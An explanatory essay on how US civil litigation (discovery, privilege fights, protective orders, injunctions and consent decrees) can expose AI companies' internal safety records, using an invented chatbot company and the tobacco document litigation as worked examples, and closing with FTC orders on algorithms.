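# Lawsuits as a Source of AI Safety Knowledge and Standards: Discovery, Injunctions and Consent Decrees

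## How a lawsuit forces a company to disclose and to change

In a civil lawsuit, a plaintiff asks a court to make a defendant pay money or change its conduct. Two features of US lawsuits are of interest to people who study AI safety. The first is discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must give the other relevant documents, data and sworn testimony. The second is the injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, which a judge may issue at the end of the case. An injunction can cover even a product's settings. Companies often prefer to negotiate the terms in a settlement, which is called a consent decree when a court enters it as its own order.

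AI companies hold most of the evidence about how their products treat the people who use them: stored conversations, tests from before release, messages in which staff argue over the results. Audits and disclosure laws bring some of this out, within limits. A lawsuit gets at it through an opponent who has a reason to look and a judge who can punish refusal. Plaintiffs have filed hundreds of suits over the design of social media, AI products and games, by the count in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Technology Design on Trial*. (The institute is a technology policy center at Georgetown University.)

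Larkfield, an invented company, runs a chatbot called Pip. A sixteen-year-old talks to Pip every night for four months and is then hospitalized for a mental-health crisis. His mother thinks the chatbot made him worse, and she finds a lawyer.

### The complaint, and who files one

The lawyer starts the suit by filing a complaint. If she files in federal court, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure apply, as they have since 1938 (U.S. Courts, *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*). State courts have their own rules, which are often close copies of the federal ones.

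A complaint can be brief. Rule 8, as reprinted in LexisNexis' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2025), requires a "short and plain statement" of the claim and a demand for relief. Under Rule 11, the lawyer vouches that her factual claims have evidence behind them or, for claims she identifies as not yet supported, that they probably will after discovery. With that label, she may properly write that Larkfield believed Pip was harming teenagers without yet having a document to prove it. Press coverage of lawsuits constantly confuses allegations, evidence and findings. At this point the claim is an allegation. An internal email on the subject would be evidence for it, and a jury's verdict, or a judge's ruling after weighing the evidence, would be a finding.

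The mother isn't the only person who might sue Larkfield, and what a lawsuit reveals depends largely on who brings it, because the claims determine what a plaintiff can request in discovery. A newspaper suing over copyright can ask about training data and how often Pip reproduces articles, but it has no obvious way to ask about suicide-prevention tests. A competitor alleging unfair competition or stolen trade secrets gets contracts, strategy papers and executives' messages. Injured users and their families get closest to the safety work, since their claims depend on what the company knew about the danger and what it did.

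State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, have an advantage over all of these. Under the consumer protection laws of nearly every state, an attorney general investigating a company can demand documents, written answers and testimony before filing suit, usually through a subpoena or a "civil investigative demand". Larkfield can ask a court to narrow the demand, but if it ignores it, the attorney general can get a court order. Private plaintiffs have almost nothing comparable. Federal Rule 27 lets a future plaintiff question witnesses early, but only to preserve testimony for a suit that she can't yet bring. So a state's complaint may quote a company's internal messages on the day of filing, while a family's complaint has to rely on the family's own records and public information.

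### The motion to dismiss

Larkfield first moves to dismiss the case under Rule 12(b)(6), for failure to state a claim. The judge assumes that the mother's factual allegations are true and considers whether the law would then give her a remedy. Since two Supreme Court decisions, in 2007 and 2009, the allegations must also make her claim plausible, not merely conceivable.

Technology companies tend to invoke Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. They also tend to invoke the First Amendment, on the theory that the product's output is protected speech. Section 230 applies less clearly to a chatbot than to a discussion forum, because Larkfield's own model writes Pip's replies. Larkfield may also cite its terms of service and ask the judge to send the dispute to arbitration, a private process with much less discovery.

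If Larkfield wins the motion to dismiss, the case may well end there, with its files still closed. If it loses, the court has not found that it did anything wrong, and the ruling is not evidence about Pip. But the denial changes Larkfield's practical position a great deal. Discovery can in theory begin once the two sides have met to plan it, but many judges delay it while a motion to dismiss is pending, so companies often don't have to open their files until the motion is denied. Continuing the case also exposes Larkfield to legal fees and embarrassment. Ahead of trials set for January 2026, the Knight-Georgetown Institute observed that suits against platforms were increasingly getting past this stage, leaving lawyers in "uncharted territory" about what to ask for next.

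By now sixty other families have sued Larkfield. Under a federal statute, a panel of judges can assign similar suits from around the country to one judge for pre-trial work. This is called multidistrict litigation, and it is the federal form of a coordinated proceeding. California and some other states have their own versions. The families can then share one production of documents and one round of testimony, and split the cost of litigation that none of them could afford alone. Rule 16.1, the first federal civil rule written for multidistrict litigation, took effect on December 1, 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, *Amendments to Federal Rules*, 2025).

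Sixty trials would take years, so the judge and the lawyers pick a few cases to try first, in what are called bellwether trials. A verdict in one of them doesn't bind the other families, but both sides use it to estimate what the remaining suits are worth, and then they usually negotiate.

### Discovery

Rule 26, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, sets the scope of discovery. The mother may obtain any nonprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. The material doesn't have to be admissible at trial.

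Access to information was explicitly added to that list in 2015, for a reason that bears directly on AI cases. An individual plaintiff may have almost nothing to disclose while the company has vast amounts. According to the committee notes in the Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the burden "lies heavier on the party who has more information, and properly so", though they add that a defendant's wealth doesn't justify unlimited requests. The mother will probably lose if she asks for every conversation Pip has ever had, but she has a decent chance if she asks for a sample, from one year and without names, of conversations that Larkfield's own filter flagged as showing a minor in distress.

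She makes that request under Rule 34. It must describe what she wants with reasonable particularity, and Larkfield normally has 30 days to respond. Larkfield can object, but it must give specific grounds and say whether it is holding anything back because of the objection. The rule covers data in any medium and entitles her to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" what Larkfield has. Because the rule allows testing, her expert could ask to run the version of Pip that the boy used, with a fixed set of prompts, and record the replies. Larkfield would object that this exposes trade secrets and costs too much, and the judge would have to decide.

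Unless the plaintiff gets to test the model herself, Rule 34 reaches only what already exists. If nobody at Larkfield ever measured how Pip responds to a distressed teenager after three hours of conversation, Larkfield has no measurement to produce. Discovery is good at showing what a company recorded and what it did in response, but as a way of learning how a model behaves, it is only as good as the company's own testing.

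Next, lawyers take depositions, questioning witnesses under oath before trial. Each side can take ten without special permission, each limited to one day of seven hours. A lawyer can show an engineer a message he wrote three years ago and ask what it meant. She can also name the company itself as the witness under Rule 30(b)(6). Larkfield must then choose someone to testify to what the organization knows or can reasonably find out, so that person can't avoid a question by saying that a different team handled the matter. Each side can also send the other up to 25 written questions to answer under oath.

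All this depends on the records surviving. Suppose Larkfield automatically deletes conversations after 30 days. Courts have long held that a party must preserve relevant material once litigation is reasonably foreseeable, which can be well before anyone sues. A letter from the mother's lawyer would trigger that duty. The company may then have to interrupt its routine deletion, according to the Federal Judicial Center notes.

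If Larkfield fails to take reasonable steps to preserve the data and they can't be recovered, the penalty depends on intent. If the loss was careless and hurts the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. Only if Larkfield meant to deprive the mother of the evidence may the judge presume that it was unfavorable, tell the jury to do the same, or enter judgment against the company. The committee reasoned that careless people lose helpful evidence as well as damaging evidence, so carelessness alone doesn't show what was in the file. That logic is fair, but it leaves a gap because the rule doesn't apply to information lost before the duty to preserve began. A company that adopts a short retention period long before it expects any dispute can end up with little to produce and face no sanction under this rule.

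If Larkfield openly disobeys an order to produce documents, the judge can treat disputed facts as established against it, bar its defenses, or enter judgment for the plaintiff.

Few other countries have anything like American discovery, which was itself a "striking and imaginative departure from tradition", in a phrase quoted in *Discovery Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. In Germany each side mostly submits the documents it relies on, and a judge may order production of particular ones. English courts do require parties to disclose documents that hurt their own case, but lawyers don't normally question the other side's employees before trial. The European Union is moving slightly toward the American model. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, lets a claimant with a plausible case ask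 a court to order disclosure of relevant evidence.

### What stands between the files and the public

Larkfield has now searched its systems. Several things still separate what it found from anything a safety researcher could read.

The company withholds some of the requested material as privileged. Privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications with a lawyer made for legal advice. It protects the communication, not the underlying facts, so copying a lawyer on ordinary test results doesn't protect the results. A related protection covers material prepared for litigation, so a safety study that Larkfield's lawyers commission after the suit begins is much harder to get than a routine test from before launch. The company must describe each item or category of items it withholds well enough for the other side to assess whether the protection applies.

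A conversation with a chatbot generally doesn't count as a conversation with a lawyer. Axios' *Musk-OpenAI case shows chatbot evidence risk* reports that in February 2026 a federal judge ruled a man's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, admissible in a criminal case against him, even though he had them to prepare for talks with his lawyer. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but this one should worry both sides of the Larkfield case because the company's staff probably ask chatbots questions all day, and the boy's conversations with products other than Pip may be evidence about what caused his crisis.

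Under the crime-fraud exception, a client also loses the privilege if it used the legal advice to further a crime or fraud. If Larkfield's executives asked their lawyers how to answer for harm already done, that stays private, but the privilege doesn't cover communications they used to hide test results from a court, even if the lawyers didn't know about the plan. The mother can't read the documents to check for such a scheme, so she has to show the judge enough to support a reasonable, good-faith belief that reading them might reveal one. The judge may then examine them privately.

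Most of the remaining documents go to her lawyers under a protective order, a court order limiting who may see material produced in discovery and how they may use it. Rule 26(c) requires good cause for such an order and lists trade secrets and confidential research among the grounds. In a big case, the two sides usually agree on one order at the start and let the company's lawyers mark documents "confidential" as they produce them. An AI researcher the mother hires as an expert may then read Larkfield's internal evaluations for months but be unable to publish anything about them, or pass them to a regulator, without permission.

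Even without a protective order, very little of the material handed over in a federal lawsuit would reach the public file. Under Rule 5(d), in the LexisNexis text, parties must not file deposition transcripts, written answers, or document requests and responses until someone uses them in the case or the judge orders them filed. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that pre-trial depositions and written answers aren't public components of a civil trial, and that a court may stop a party from publishing what it learned through them.

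Suppose Larkfield produces 300,000 documents and her lawyers attach 200 of them to their motions. Those 200 become court records, which the public has a presumptive right to see. But Larkfield can ask the judge to seal them, which keeps them from public view, and the judge may seal some and require versions of others with passages blacked out. The judge can unseal them later, sometimes because a newspaper has asked. More documents become public at trial, since lawyers show exhibits in open court. The rest stay out of public view, and when the case ends, the protective order will typically require her lawyers to return or destroy them.

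The case probably won't go to trial, since only about one in a hundred federal civil cases does. Larkfield's best time to settle is after the other side has read its most damaging documents but before they become public. A private settlement normally includes a payment, a denial of wrongdoing and a confidentiality agreement, which would prevent the mother from telling anyone what she has learned about Pip.

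Lawyers choose the documents that surface because they help one side, and nobody outside the case can check the much larger set they came from. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a damning message alone whether it is typical of the company or the only one of its kind.

### Money, orders and contempt

If the mother wins at trial, the jury awards damages to compensate for the harm and, if the conduct was especially bad, a further sum as punishment. A state suing under its consumer protection law can ask for civil penalties, which go to the government and are usually charged per violation. The maximum under California's unfair competition law is $2,500 per violation, so if each of 100,000 affected teenagers counted as one violation, the total could reach $250 million, though the parties would argue at length over how to count violations. States may also allege a public nuisance, which is an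 unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. The remedy is abatement, meaning court-ordered measures that remove the interference.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Platform Design* (2025), a working draft based on nearly 100 remedies and settlements, argues that payments alone may not affect future harm if a technology company can easily absorb them. That seems right for a single verdict against a very large company, but less obviously so for a small company or for one facing thousands of similar claims, which has a strong reason to fix the product before the next bellwether trial.

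An injunction can require the company to change the product, but the mother may not be able to get one. A federal court will ordinarily require her to show a real threat of future injury to her or her son, and he no longer uses Pip. Attorneys general usually don't have this problem, because state statutes authorize them to seek injunctions on the public's behalf. States are therefore the more likely source of court-ordered rules for chatbots.

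If the state sues Larkfield and wins, the judge can't simply order the company to make Pip safe for minors. Under Rule 65(d), which the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* reproduces, every injunction must give its reasons, "state its terms specifically" and describe the required or forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring to the complaint or any other document. A commentary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, gives the example of an order not to use the trade secrets "described in the plaintiff's complaint", which fails this requirement. State rules can be just as strict, and the Idaho Supreme Court publishes one in nearly identical words. Read literally, the requirement also stops a judge from telling Larkfield to follow an outside body's AI safety standard without writing the terms into the order.

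The judge needs a safety specification, which is a requirement precise enough that a test can show whether the product meets it. "Whenever Pip's distress filter flags a message from an account registered to a minor, the next reply must show a crisis line" would qualify. The order would bind Larkfield, its officers and employees, and anyone actively working with them who has notice of it, but not unrelated chatbot companies.

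Larkfield might well prefer a consent decree. It avoids a finding of liability and gets a say in the wording, while the state gets its terms without risking a loss at trial. The parties can agree to more than a judge could have imposed after trial, which is one reason detailed requirements tend to appear in settlements. The Knight-Georgetown Institute draft collects examples from outside AI. The e-cigarette maker Juul had to appoint a compliance officer for its marketing limits and age checks, and its settlement lets attorneys general inspect documents. Opioid companies had to stop paying staff in ways that rewarded higher sales volume. Police departments have accepted teams of outside monitors with broad authority. A term's inclusion in the draft isn't evidence that it worked. A settlement with a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission can contain similar provisions, but it is called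 a consent order and is issued by the agency rather than a court.

A court can enforce an injunction or a consent decree through contempt, its power to punish disobedience. A judge can fine Larkfield daily until it complies or, under Rule 70, have someone else carry out the required act at Larkfield's expense. Either party can later ask the judge to change the order, but the company has to obey it as written until the judge does.

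The order's wording matters again here, because the Supreme Court has held that courts should not use civil contempt where there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the order forbade the conduct. If Pip's filter flags a teenager's message and no crisis line appears, the state can prove a violation from the logs. If Larkfield raises the filter's threshold so that it flags half as many messages, the company has arguably still complied with the order as written, because the state did not ask for a rule about the filter.

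## Tobacco: how internal documents became a public archive

Smokers began suing American cigarette companies in the early 1950s, after the first strong studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer, and for four decades they collected nothing. The companies' internal files stayed closed for most of that time. Then a leak in 1994 and a lawsuit by the state of Minnesota opened them, and anyone can now read them online. People who want the courts to make another industry's files public usually have this case in mind.

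### Forty years of losing

In the early suits the companies argued that nobody had proved that smoking causes cancer. R.J. Reynolds won one such case in 1960, against a smoker named Lartigue. The trial judge was sure that the jury had found causation unproven and considered nothing further. The appeals court upheld the verdict, reasoning that a manufacturer doesn't insure its customers against unknowable dangers. But Reynolds had in its files a 1953 survey of cancer research by one of its own scientists, Claude Teague, who concluded that studies of patients tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In *Decades of Deceit*, Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999) are certain that such documents would have changed the verdict. They were Minnesota's lawyers, so they aren't neutral, and Lartigue's experts could have cited the same literature that Teague reviewed. Still, Reynolds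 would have struggled to call the danger unknowable if the jury had seen his survey.

In the 1980s the companies switched to arguing that everybody knew smoking was dangerous, so smokers had freely chosen the risk. They also made lawsuits ruinously expensive for plaintiffs. A lawyer for Reynolds, paraphrasing General Patton, wrote in 1988 that the company had won its cases by making the other side spend all of its money.

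*Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, a New Jersey suit, was the first case in which a court compelled the tobacco industry to release thousands of pages of confidential documents. A jury awarded the smoker's widower $400,000 in 1988, but an appeals court threw out the award. By 1993 the family's lawyers were asking to leave tobacco litigation because of the expense. In a companion case, Judge H. Lee Sarokin found enough evidence of fraud to override the companies' claims of privilege, but the appeals court vacated that ruling on procedural grounds and removed him from the case.

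The first major disclosure came from outside the courts. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, had been smuggling copies of the company's papers out of the office. A set of them reached Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), on May 12, 1994. Glantz (2025), in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here*, counts 1,381 documents and about 9,000 pages, though Minnesota's lawyers put the leak at about 4,000 pages. In a 1963 memo, Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The company sued the university to stop it from distributing the papers, and lost.

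The archive began with documents that Williams stole from one company's law firm. The leak was limited to what passed through that firm, and nobody could use it to make an executive at another company answer questions under oath.

### How Minnesota got the files

Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the tobacco industry in August 1994 to recover what the state and the insurer had spent on treating sick smokers. Because the state was not itself a smoker, the companies couldn't argue that it had chosen the risk. The suit concentrated on what the companies had done and said, and under the consumer protection statutes it invoked, Minnesota didn't have to show that any particular smoker had relied on a false statement.

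The companies offered to hand over whatever they had already produced in other cases, and many observers thought little of importance remained undisclosed. Brown & Williamson had produced 1,350 pages before 1994, and in Minnesota it eventually produced more than four million. Philip Morris's production rose from about 140,000 pages to more than six million. Together, the defendants produced about 35 million pages.

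Getting the documents took more than three years. Roberta Walburn, one of Minnesota's two lead lawyers, describes the process in the Minnesota Historical Society's *Transcript—Roberta Walburn* (2023). Her team asked for documents in about a hundred categories and received only objections. The companies claimed not to understand words such as "addictive". Every month the plaintiffs took the ten or so most important disputes back to the judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick. They also asked him to set up a document depository under a third party, because the lawyer in *Cipollone* had warned them about his own experience. He had read papers in his opponents' offices, a few boxes at a time, and couldn't tell whether he had seen a box before. The case ended up with two depositories, one in Minneapolis and one in Guildford, England, where British American Tobacco (BAT), Brown & Williamson's parent, put its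 papers.

Walburn's team then guessed that the industry had catalogued its own files, since it had been facing lawsuits for forty years. In March 1995 Fitzpatrick ordered each side to produce any index it had. Philip Morris' lead lawyer said there weren't any. Walburn kept asking every week until an industry lawyer said at a small meeting that "we don't have indexes, we have databases".

When Fitzpatrick ordered the companies to hand over their databases, they replied that the databases were their lawyers' confidential work and too large for him to inspect. Reynolds put the cost of its database at $90 million. Fitzpatrick read samples and ruled that the plaintiffs could have the date, author, recipient, title and type of each document, but not the lawyers' comments. He calculated that without the indexed details, five lawyers reading a page a minute would need nine years to read nine million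 pages. The dispute lasted sixteen months and involved eight orders from Fitzpatrick and appeals up to the US Supreme Court.

The indexes let the plaintiffs search by scientist or date and learn the companies' vocabulary. Requests about marketing to children had turned up little. The plaintiffs learned from the indexes that the companies wrote about "young adults", so they asked again using that term. A plaintiff suing an AI company could easily make the same mistake by asking about "safety incidents" when the staff file them under another name.

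Some of the evidence never became public. Philip Morris did sensitive research at a laboratory it owned in Cologne, and Fitzpatrick called the company's failure to search its affiliates' files an egregious attempt to hide information. A handwritten note from the files of the company's research director, Thomas Osdene, contains instructions to ship documents to Cologne and a promise to destroy important letters after acting on them. Osdene invoked the right against self-incrimination when asked about the note under oath. American Tobacco never fully obeyed its orders to produce documents. Fitzpatrick told the jury that it could assume the missing research was unfavorable, and he imposed $500,000 in penalties on the company and Brown & Williamson, which had absorbed it, at a time when Philip Morris alone was spending $1.2 million a week on tobacco litigation.

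### The fight over privilege

The companies claimed privilege over more than 230,000 documents, including thousands of scientific reports. Minnesota's lawyers planned from the start to challenge these claims, but they waited more than two years, until they had enough unprivileged documents to use as evidence. They argued that much of the material was science the companies had merely routed through lawyers, so it had never been privileged. They also argued that even if some of it was privileged, the crime-fraud exception applied, because the companies' lawyers had helped the industry deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

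Reynolds' files show how the company routed research through its lawyers. Alan Rodgman, a company scientist, began writing reports on smoking and disease in the 1950s. The title page of one 1955 report gives its subject as lung cancer and smoking and doesn't indicate that he wrote it for a lawyer. In a list for the court four decades later, Reynolds described it as a confidential report to help its legal department give advice.

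On May 9, 1997, Fitzpatrick ruled that Minnesota had made a preliminary showing of crime or fraud. He calculated that one person, spending five minutes on each document, would need more than six years to check the companies' privilege claims. So he sorted the documents into categories, such as scientific research and public statements about health. He had Mark Gehan, a private lawyer, serve as special master, an outsider who examines disputes and reports to the judge. Gehan read a random sample from each category and heard the companies' objections, partly in private. When the companies learned which documents were in the sample, they dropped their privilege claims over many of them. Gehan kept those documents in the sample so that the companies could not skew the result.

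The companies argued that due process entitled them to a ruling on every document. They had a point, because a judge who rules on a whole category may release some communications that would have stayed private if reviewed individually. Minnesota's Supreme Court called line-by-line review impossible and let the order stand, without deciding whether ruling by category was proper.

In February 1998, after the trial had started, Gehan recommended releasing about 39,000 documents. He found it probable that the companies had agreed among themselves to limit research on smoking and health, and that their lawyers had driven the suppression of research. The US Supreme Court refused to intervene on April 6. *First of 39-thousand secret tobacco documents* (McCallum, 1998), a report from the trial, describes the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Michael Ciresi, questioning a witness about some of the documents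 eight days later. The companies also had to send the documents to Congress, which put most of them online. Even so, Gehan's recommendation left most of the 230,000 documents private.

Gehan's findings concerned privilege, and no jury ruled on Minnesota's claims because the case settled on May 8, the morning Ciresi was due to give his closing argument. Individual documents could also look worse than they were. A memo that came out in April said Reynolds "invalidated" about 15 research reports a year, but the Minnesota Daily pointed out that nothing in court that day suggested the companies had removed reports from their files.

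### What outside science could not have found

Outside scientists had established that smoking causes cancer long before the files opened, and the surgeon general had declared nicotine addictive in 1988. The files added very little to medical knowledge, but they were evidence of what the companies had known, when they had known it, and why they designed cigarettes as they did.

In 1958 three British tobacco scientists toured the American companies and reported that, with one exception, everyone they met accepted that smoking causes lung cancer. Walburn ranks their report among the ten best documents in the case because it is early and covers several companies. Forty years later, Philip Morris's chief executive testified at the Minnesota trial that he didn't know whether anyone had died from smoking.

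The documents on nicotine were more surprising. Nicotine in smoke can be bound to acids, which the body absorbs slowly, or "free", which evaporates easily and acts fast. Adding ammonia compounds to tobacco makes the smoke less acidic and increases the free share, so a cigarette can have a stronger immediate effect without containing more nicotine. Minnesota presented evidence that Philip Morris began using ammonia in 1964 or 1965. Sales of its cigarettes climbed, and in 1973 Reynolds studied Marlboro to find out why. Its chemists measured the acidity of the smoke and concluded that Philip Morris was controlling it on purpose. That same year, Reynolds discussed using the technique to win more young smokers. By 1989, according to a Brown & Williamson document, every American manufacturer except Liggett was using ammonia in some cigarettes.

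An outside chemist could have measured the acidity of Marlboro smoke, as Reynolds did, but the measurement wouldn't have shown that the companies were adjusting the acidity because of its effect on the nicotine. Richard Hurt, an addiction specialist at the Mayo Clinic who became the state's first witness, was astonished by the documents, according to Walburn. The documents don't prove that ammonia made Marlboro popular. Reynolds' chemists believed that it helped, but they were guessing about a competitor's product from sales figures and smoke tests.

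The companies told Gehan that Minnesota had picked out the incriminating documents and ignored the rest. Gehan observed that the companies had all their own files but offered nothing from them to show that the selection was unrepresentative.

The files also include an explanation for why some research didn't exist. Reynolds opened an animal laboratory in 1967, and its early tests found emphysema in mice that had inhaled smoke. In 1970 it abruptly closed the laboratory and fired 26 scientists. Reynolds said it had business reasons, but a BAT memo from the time attributes the closure to a complaint from Philip Morris' president, under a tacit agreement among the American companies not to do such research in-house.

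This caution was partly a response to lawsuits. British visitors reported in 1964 that the danger of costly damages influenced the American companies more than anything else, and that a committee of lawyers controlled everything the companies did about smoking and health. The prospect of discovery therefore helped suppress the kind of knowledge that discovery later exposed. An AI company's lawyers could reason the same way about testing a chatbot.

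### The 1998 settlements

Minnesota's settlement gave the state about $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million. The companies agreed to stop misrepresenting the facts and targeting children, and to take down their billboards in the state. They also had to keep the two depositories open to the public for ten years, which Humphrey had insisted on. Most other attorneys general had filed similar suits and, in Walburn's telling, were content to take the money. Few did much discovery. Instead, they asked for the "Minnesota select set", the one or two percent of pages that her team had copied for closer study.

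The national deal, known as the Master Settlement Agreement, followed on November 23, 1998. The four largest manufacturers signed it with 52 attorneys general, representing 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories, according to *The Master Settlement Agreement*, a page from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). The other four states had already settled. Smaller manufacturers joined later, and by October 2018 the agreement bound more than fifty manufacturers, according to the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019).

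The companies agreed to pay the states about $206 billion over the first 25 years, and to keep paying after that, in amounts that rise and fall with cigarette sales. In return, the states gave up their claims. The companies also accepted limits on marketing, including an end to billboards, cartoon characters and paid product placement in films. Other terms directly addressed the Minnesota evidence. The agreement has clauses against suppressing research by agreement and against material misrepresentations, and a separate part on public access to documents (Idaho Attorney General, 2018). State courts entered the terms as consent decrees.

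For all that Minnesota had learned about ammonia and nicotine, neither settlement set any limit on what a cigarette could contain.

### United States v. Philip Morris

The federal government sued the industry in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress wrote mainly to fight organized crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies in a 1,683-page opinion on August 17, 2006. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *The RICO case turns 10 today* (2016) says that she found them "guilty", but the case was civil. She found that they had defrauded the public for decades about the health effects of smoking, manipulated nicotine and marketed to children. An appeals court upheld nearly all of these findings in 2009.

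The remedies were much weaker. The government had asked for $280 billion in past profits. In 2005, during the trial, the appeals court ruled that the racketeering law allows a judge only to prevent and restrain future violations, and that taking past profits does neither. Kessler concluded that the ruling also barred her from making the companies pay for a national program to help smokers quit. The government failed to revive either demand on appeal.

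Kessler did order the companies to stop using terms such as "light" and to publish corrective statements. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* lists the five required topics: the health effects of smoking, addiction, low-tar cigarettes, the design of cigarettes to boost nicotine, and secondhand smoke. The companies challenged the wording, and in 2015 the appeals court struck out an introduction saying that they had deliberately deceived the public, because it concerned past conduct. The first advertisements ran on television and in newspapers in November 2017, more than eleven years after the order, and signs didn't appear in shops until 2023.

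### The archive in San Francisco

Neither of the 1998 settlements provided for a permanent archive. The companies had to post their documents online but could have taken them down in 2010, according to California Healthline's *UCSF Receives $15M Grant to Post More Tobacco Industry Documents Online*. The American Legacy Foundation, which the Master Settlement Agreement had created, gave UCSF the $15 million grant to keep a permanent copy. BAT severely restricted access to its Guildford depository and refused to supply documents electronically, according to UCSF (2004), which was raising money to put them online.

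Tasker's *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review* reports that the university's collection held more than 26 million documents from several industries by the end of 2025. About 20 million of them concern tobacco, according to Glantz's *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public*. The tobacco documents include 4.9 million from the e-cigarette maker Juul, whose settlements with the states also required disclosure.

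By December 2017, the library's bibliography listed 966 publications based on the tobacco documents (UCSF Industry Documents Library, *Over 10,000 Formerly Confidential RJR Documents Posted*, 2017). At the end of 2024, the count for all industries was 1,209 (UCSF Industry Documents Library, *2024 in Review*, 2024). Some of this research would have been impossible without the documents. *The “Ultimate Prize” for Big Tobacco* describes how two researchers, Lee and Collin, compared BAT's internal sales figures for China with official import records. The gap between them, and the company's use of "transit" as a code word, pointed to large-scale smuggling.

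Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for regulation. But Walburn, who worked at the World Health Organization after the trial, recalls officials from many countries reading the documents while they negotiated the organization's tobacco treaty. It is harder to show that a document changed a policy, or even that a company's lobbying did. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence* used the archive to reconstruct how the companies coordinated their presentations to a scientific committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It found extensive coordination but couldn't establish that this had affected the committee's report.

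The archive also has gaps. Companies still withhold some papers as privileged or as trade secrets, and they destroyed others. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* points out that Japan Tobacco never joined the Master Settlement Agreement and remained opaque. But the plaintiffs' selection is only one of the archive's many collections, so a historian who suspects that a memo was unusual can look at what else its author wrote that year. This isn't possible after an ordinary lawsuit, because the unused documents go back to the company.

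### What actually reduced smoking

About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, 24 percent in 1998 and 21 percent in 2009, according to federal health surveys. Adult smoking therefore fell more slowly in the decade after the settlements than it had on average over the previous three decades. The share of high school students who had smoked in the past month fell much more, from 36 percent in 1997 to 22 percent in 2003.

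Higher prices probably explain much of this decline in smoking. The largest companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed the Master Settlement Agreement, when a pack cost about two dollars. Economists usually estimate that a 10 percent price increase cuts cigarette consumption by around 4 percent, and by more among the young, so this increase should have cut consumption by about 9 percent even if no documents had been released. States also raised tobacco taxes and banned smoking indoors in these years, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the settlement, and harder still to isolate the effect of the disclosures.

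Settlement money also paid for "truth", a national advertising campaign aimed at teenagers. *Cost-Effectiveness of Using Mass Media to Prevent Tobacco Use among Youth* concludes that the campaign saves society more than it costs, and calls it perhaps the best example of the settlement's success. The paper also says that the states severely underfund their own prevention programs. The agreement didn't require them to spend the payments on health. In Minnesota, Walburn recalls, the legislature within a few years spent money meant for tobacco control on other things.

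Because the payments depend on cigarette sales, the states also gained a financial interest in the companies' survival. Some sold their future payments to investors for cash up front. *Tobacco Settlement Asset-Backed Bonds, Series 2002* (2002), from Washington State's Tobacco Settlement Authority, offered $517.9 million of bonds backed by these payments. In 2003 an Illinois judge told Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its next settlement payment. Dozens of states that had sued Philip Morris asked the court to ease the bond requirement.

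The documents most clearly changed the argument over the facts. Companies that had denied for decades that smoking causes cancer and is addictive eventually admitted both, and Walburn thinks publication made the denials too hard to keep up. The documents also supplied much of the evidence for Kessler's findings. Their effect on the states' settlements is less certain. Mississippi, Florida and Texas settled before the 39,000 disputed documents came out, so the threat of damages and the earlier disclosures must have been enough for those three.

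Cigarettes themselves stayed outside federal control for another decade. The FDA had claimed authority over tobacco in 1996, based partly on evidence that companies manipulated nicotine, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given it that power. Congress did so in June 2009 with a law that made companies disclose their ingredients to the agency, banned most flavored cigarettes and let the FDA set limits on nicotine. Brown & Williamson's general counsel had called nicotine addictive in 1963, but the agency didn't formally propose a limit until January 2025.

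## Federal Trade Commission orders on algorithms

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has reached settlements that require companies to test algorithms for errors, notify the people an algorithm flags and, in several cases, destroy the algorithm. These settlements go further than the tobacco settlements, which did not require changes to cigarettes themselves.

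### How the agency makes an order

The FTC relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. After an investigation, the agency's staff draft a complaint and negotiate an order with the company, which normally signs without admitting anything. The commissioners vote on the proposed order and publish it for comment with an analysis of the allegations and terms, such as the one attached to a notice from the FTC (2026). They then vote again to make the order final, which doesn't require a judge's approval.

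The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Once an order is in place, it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation. If a court entered the settlement, the agency can instead ask the court to hold the company in contempt. Orders often last twenty years, and the FTC still enforces old ones. *Remarks for Venable Ad Law Symposium* (Mufarrige, 2026) cites a January 2026 request to hold payment processors in contempt of a 2015 order.

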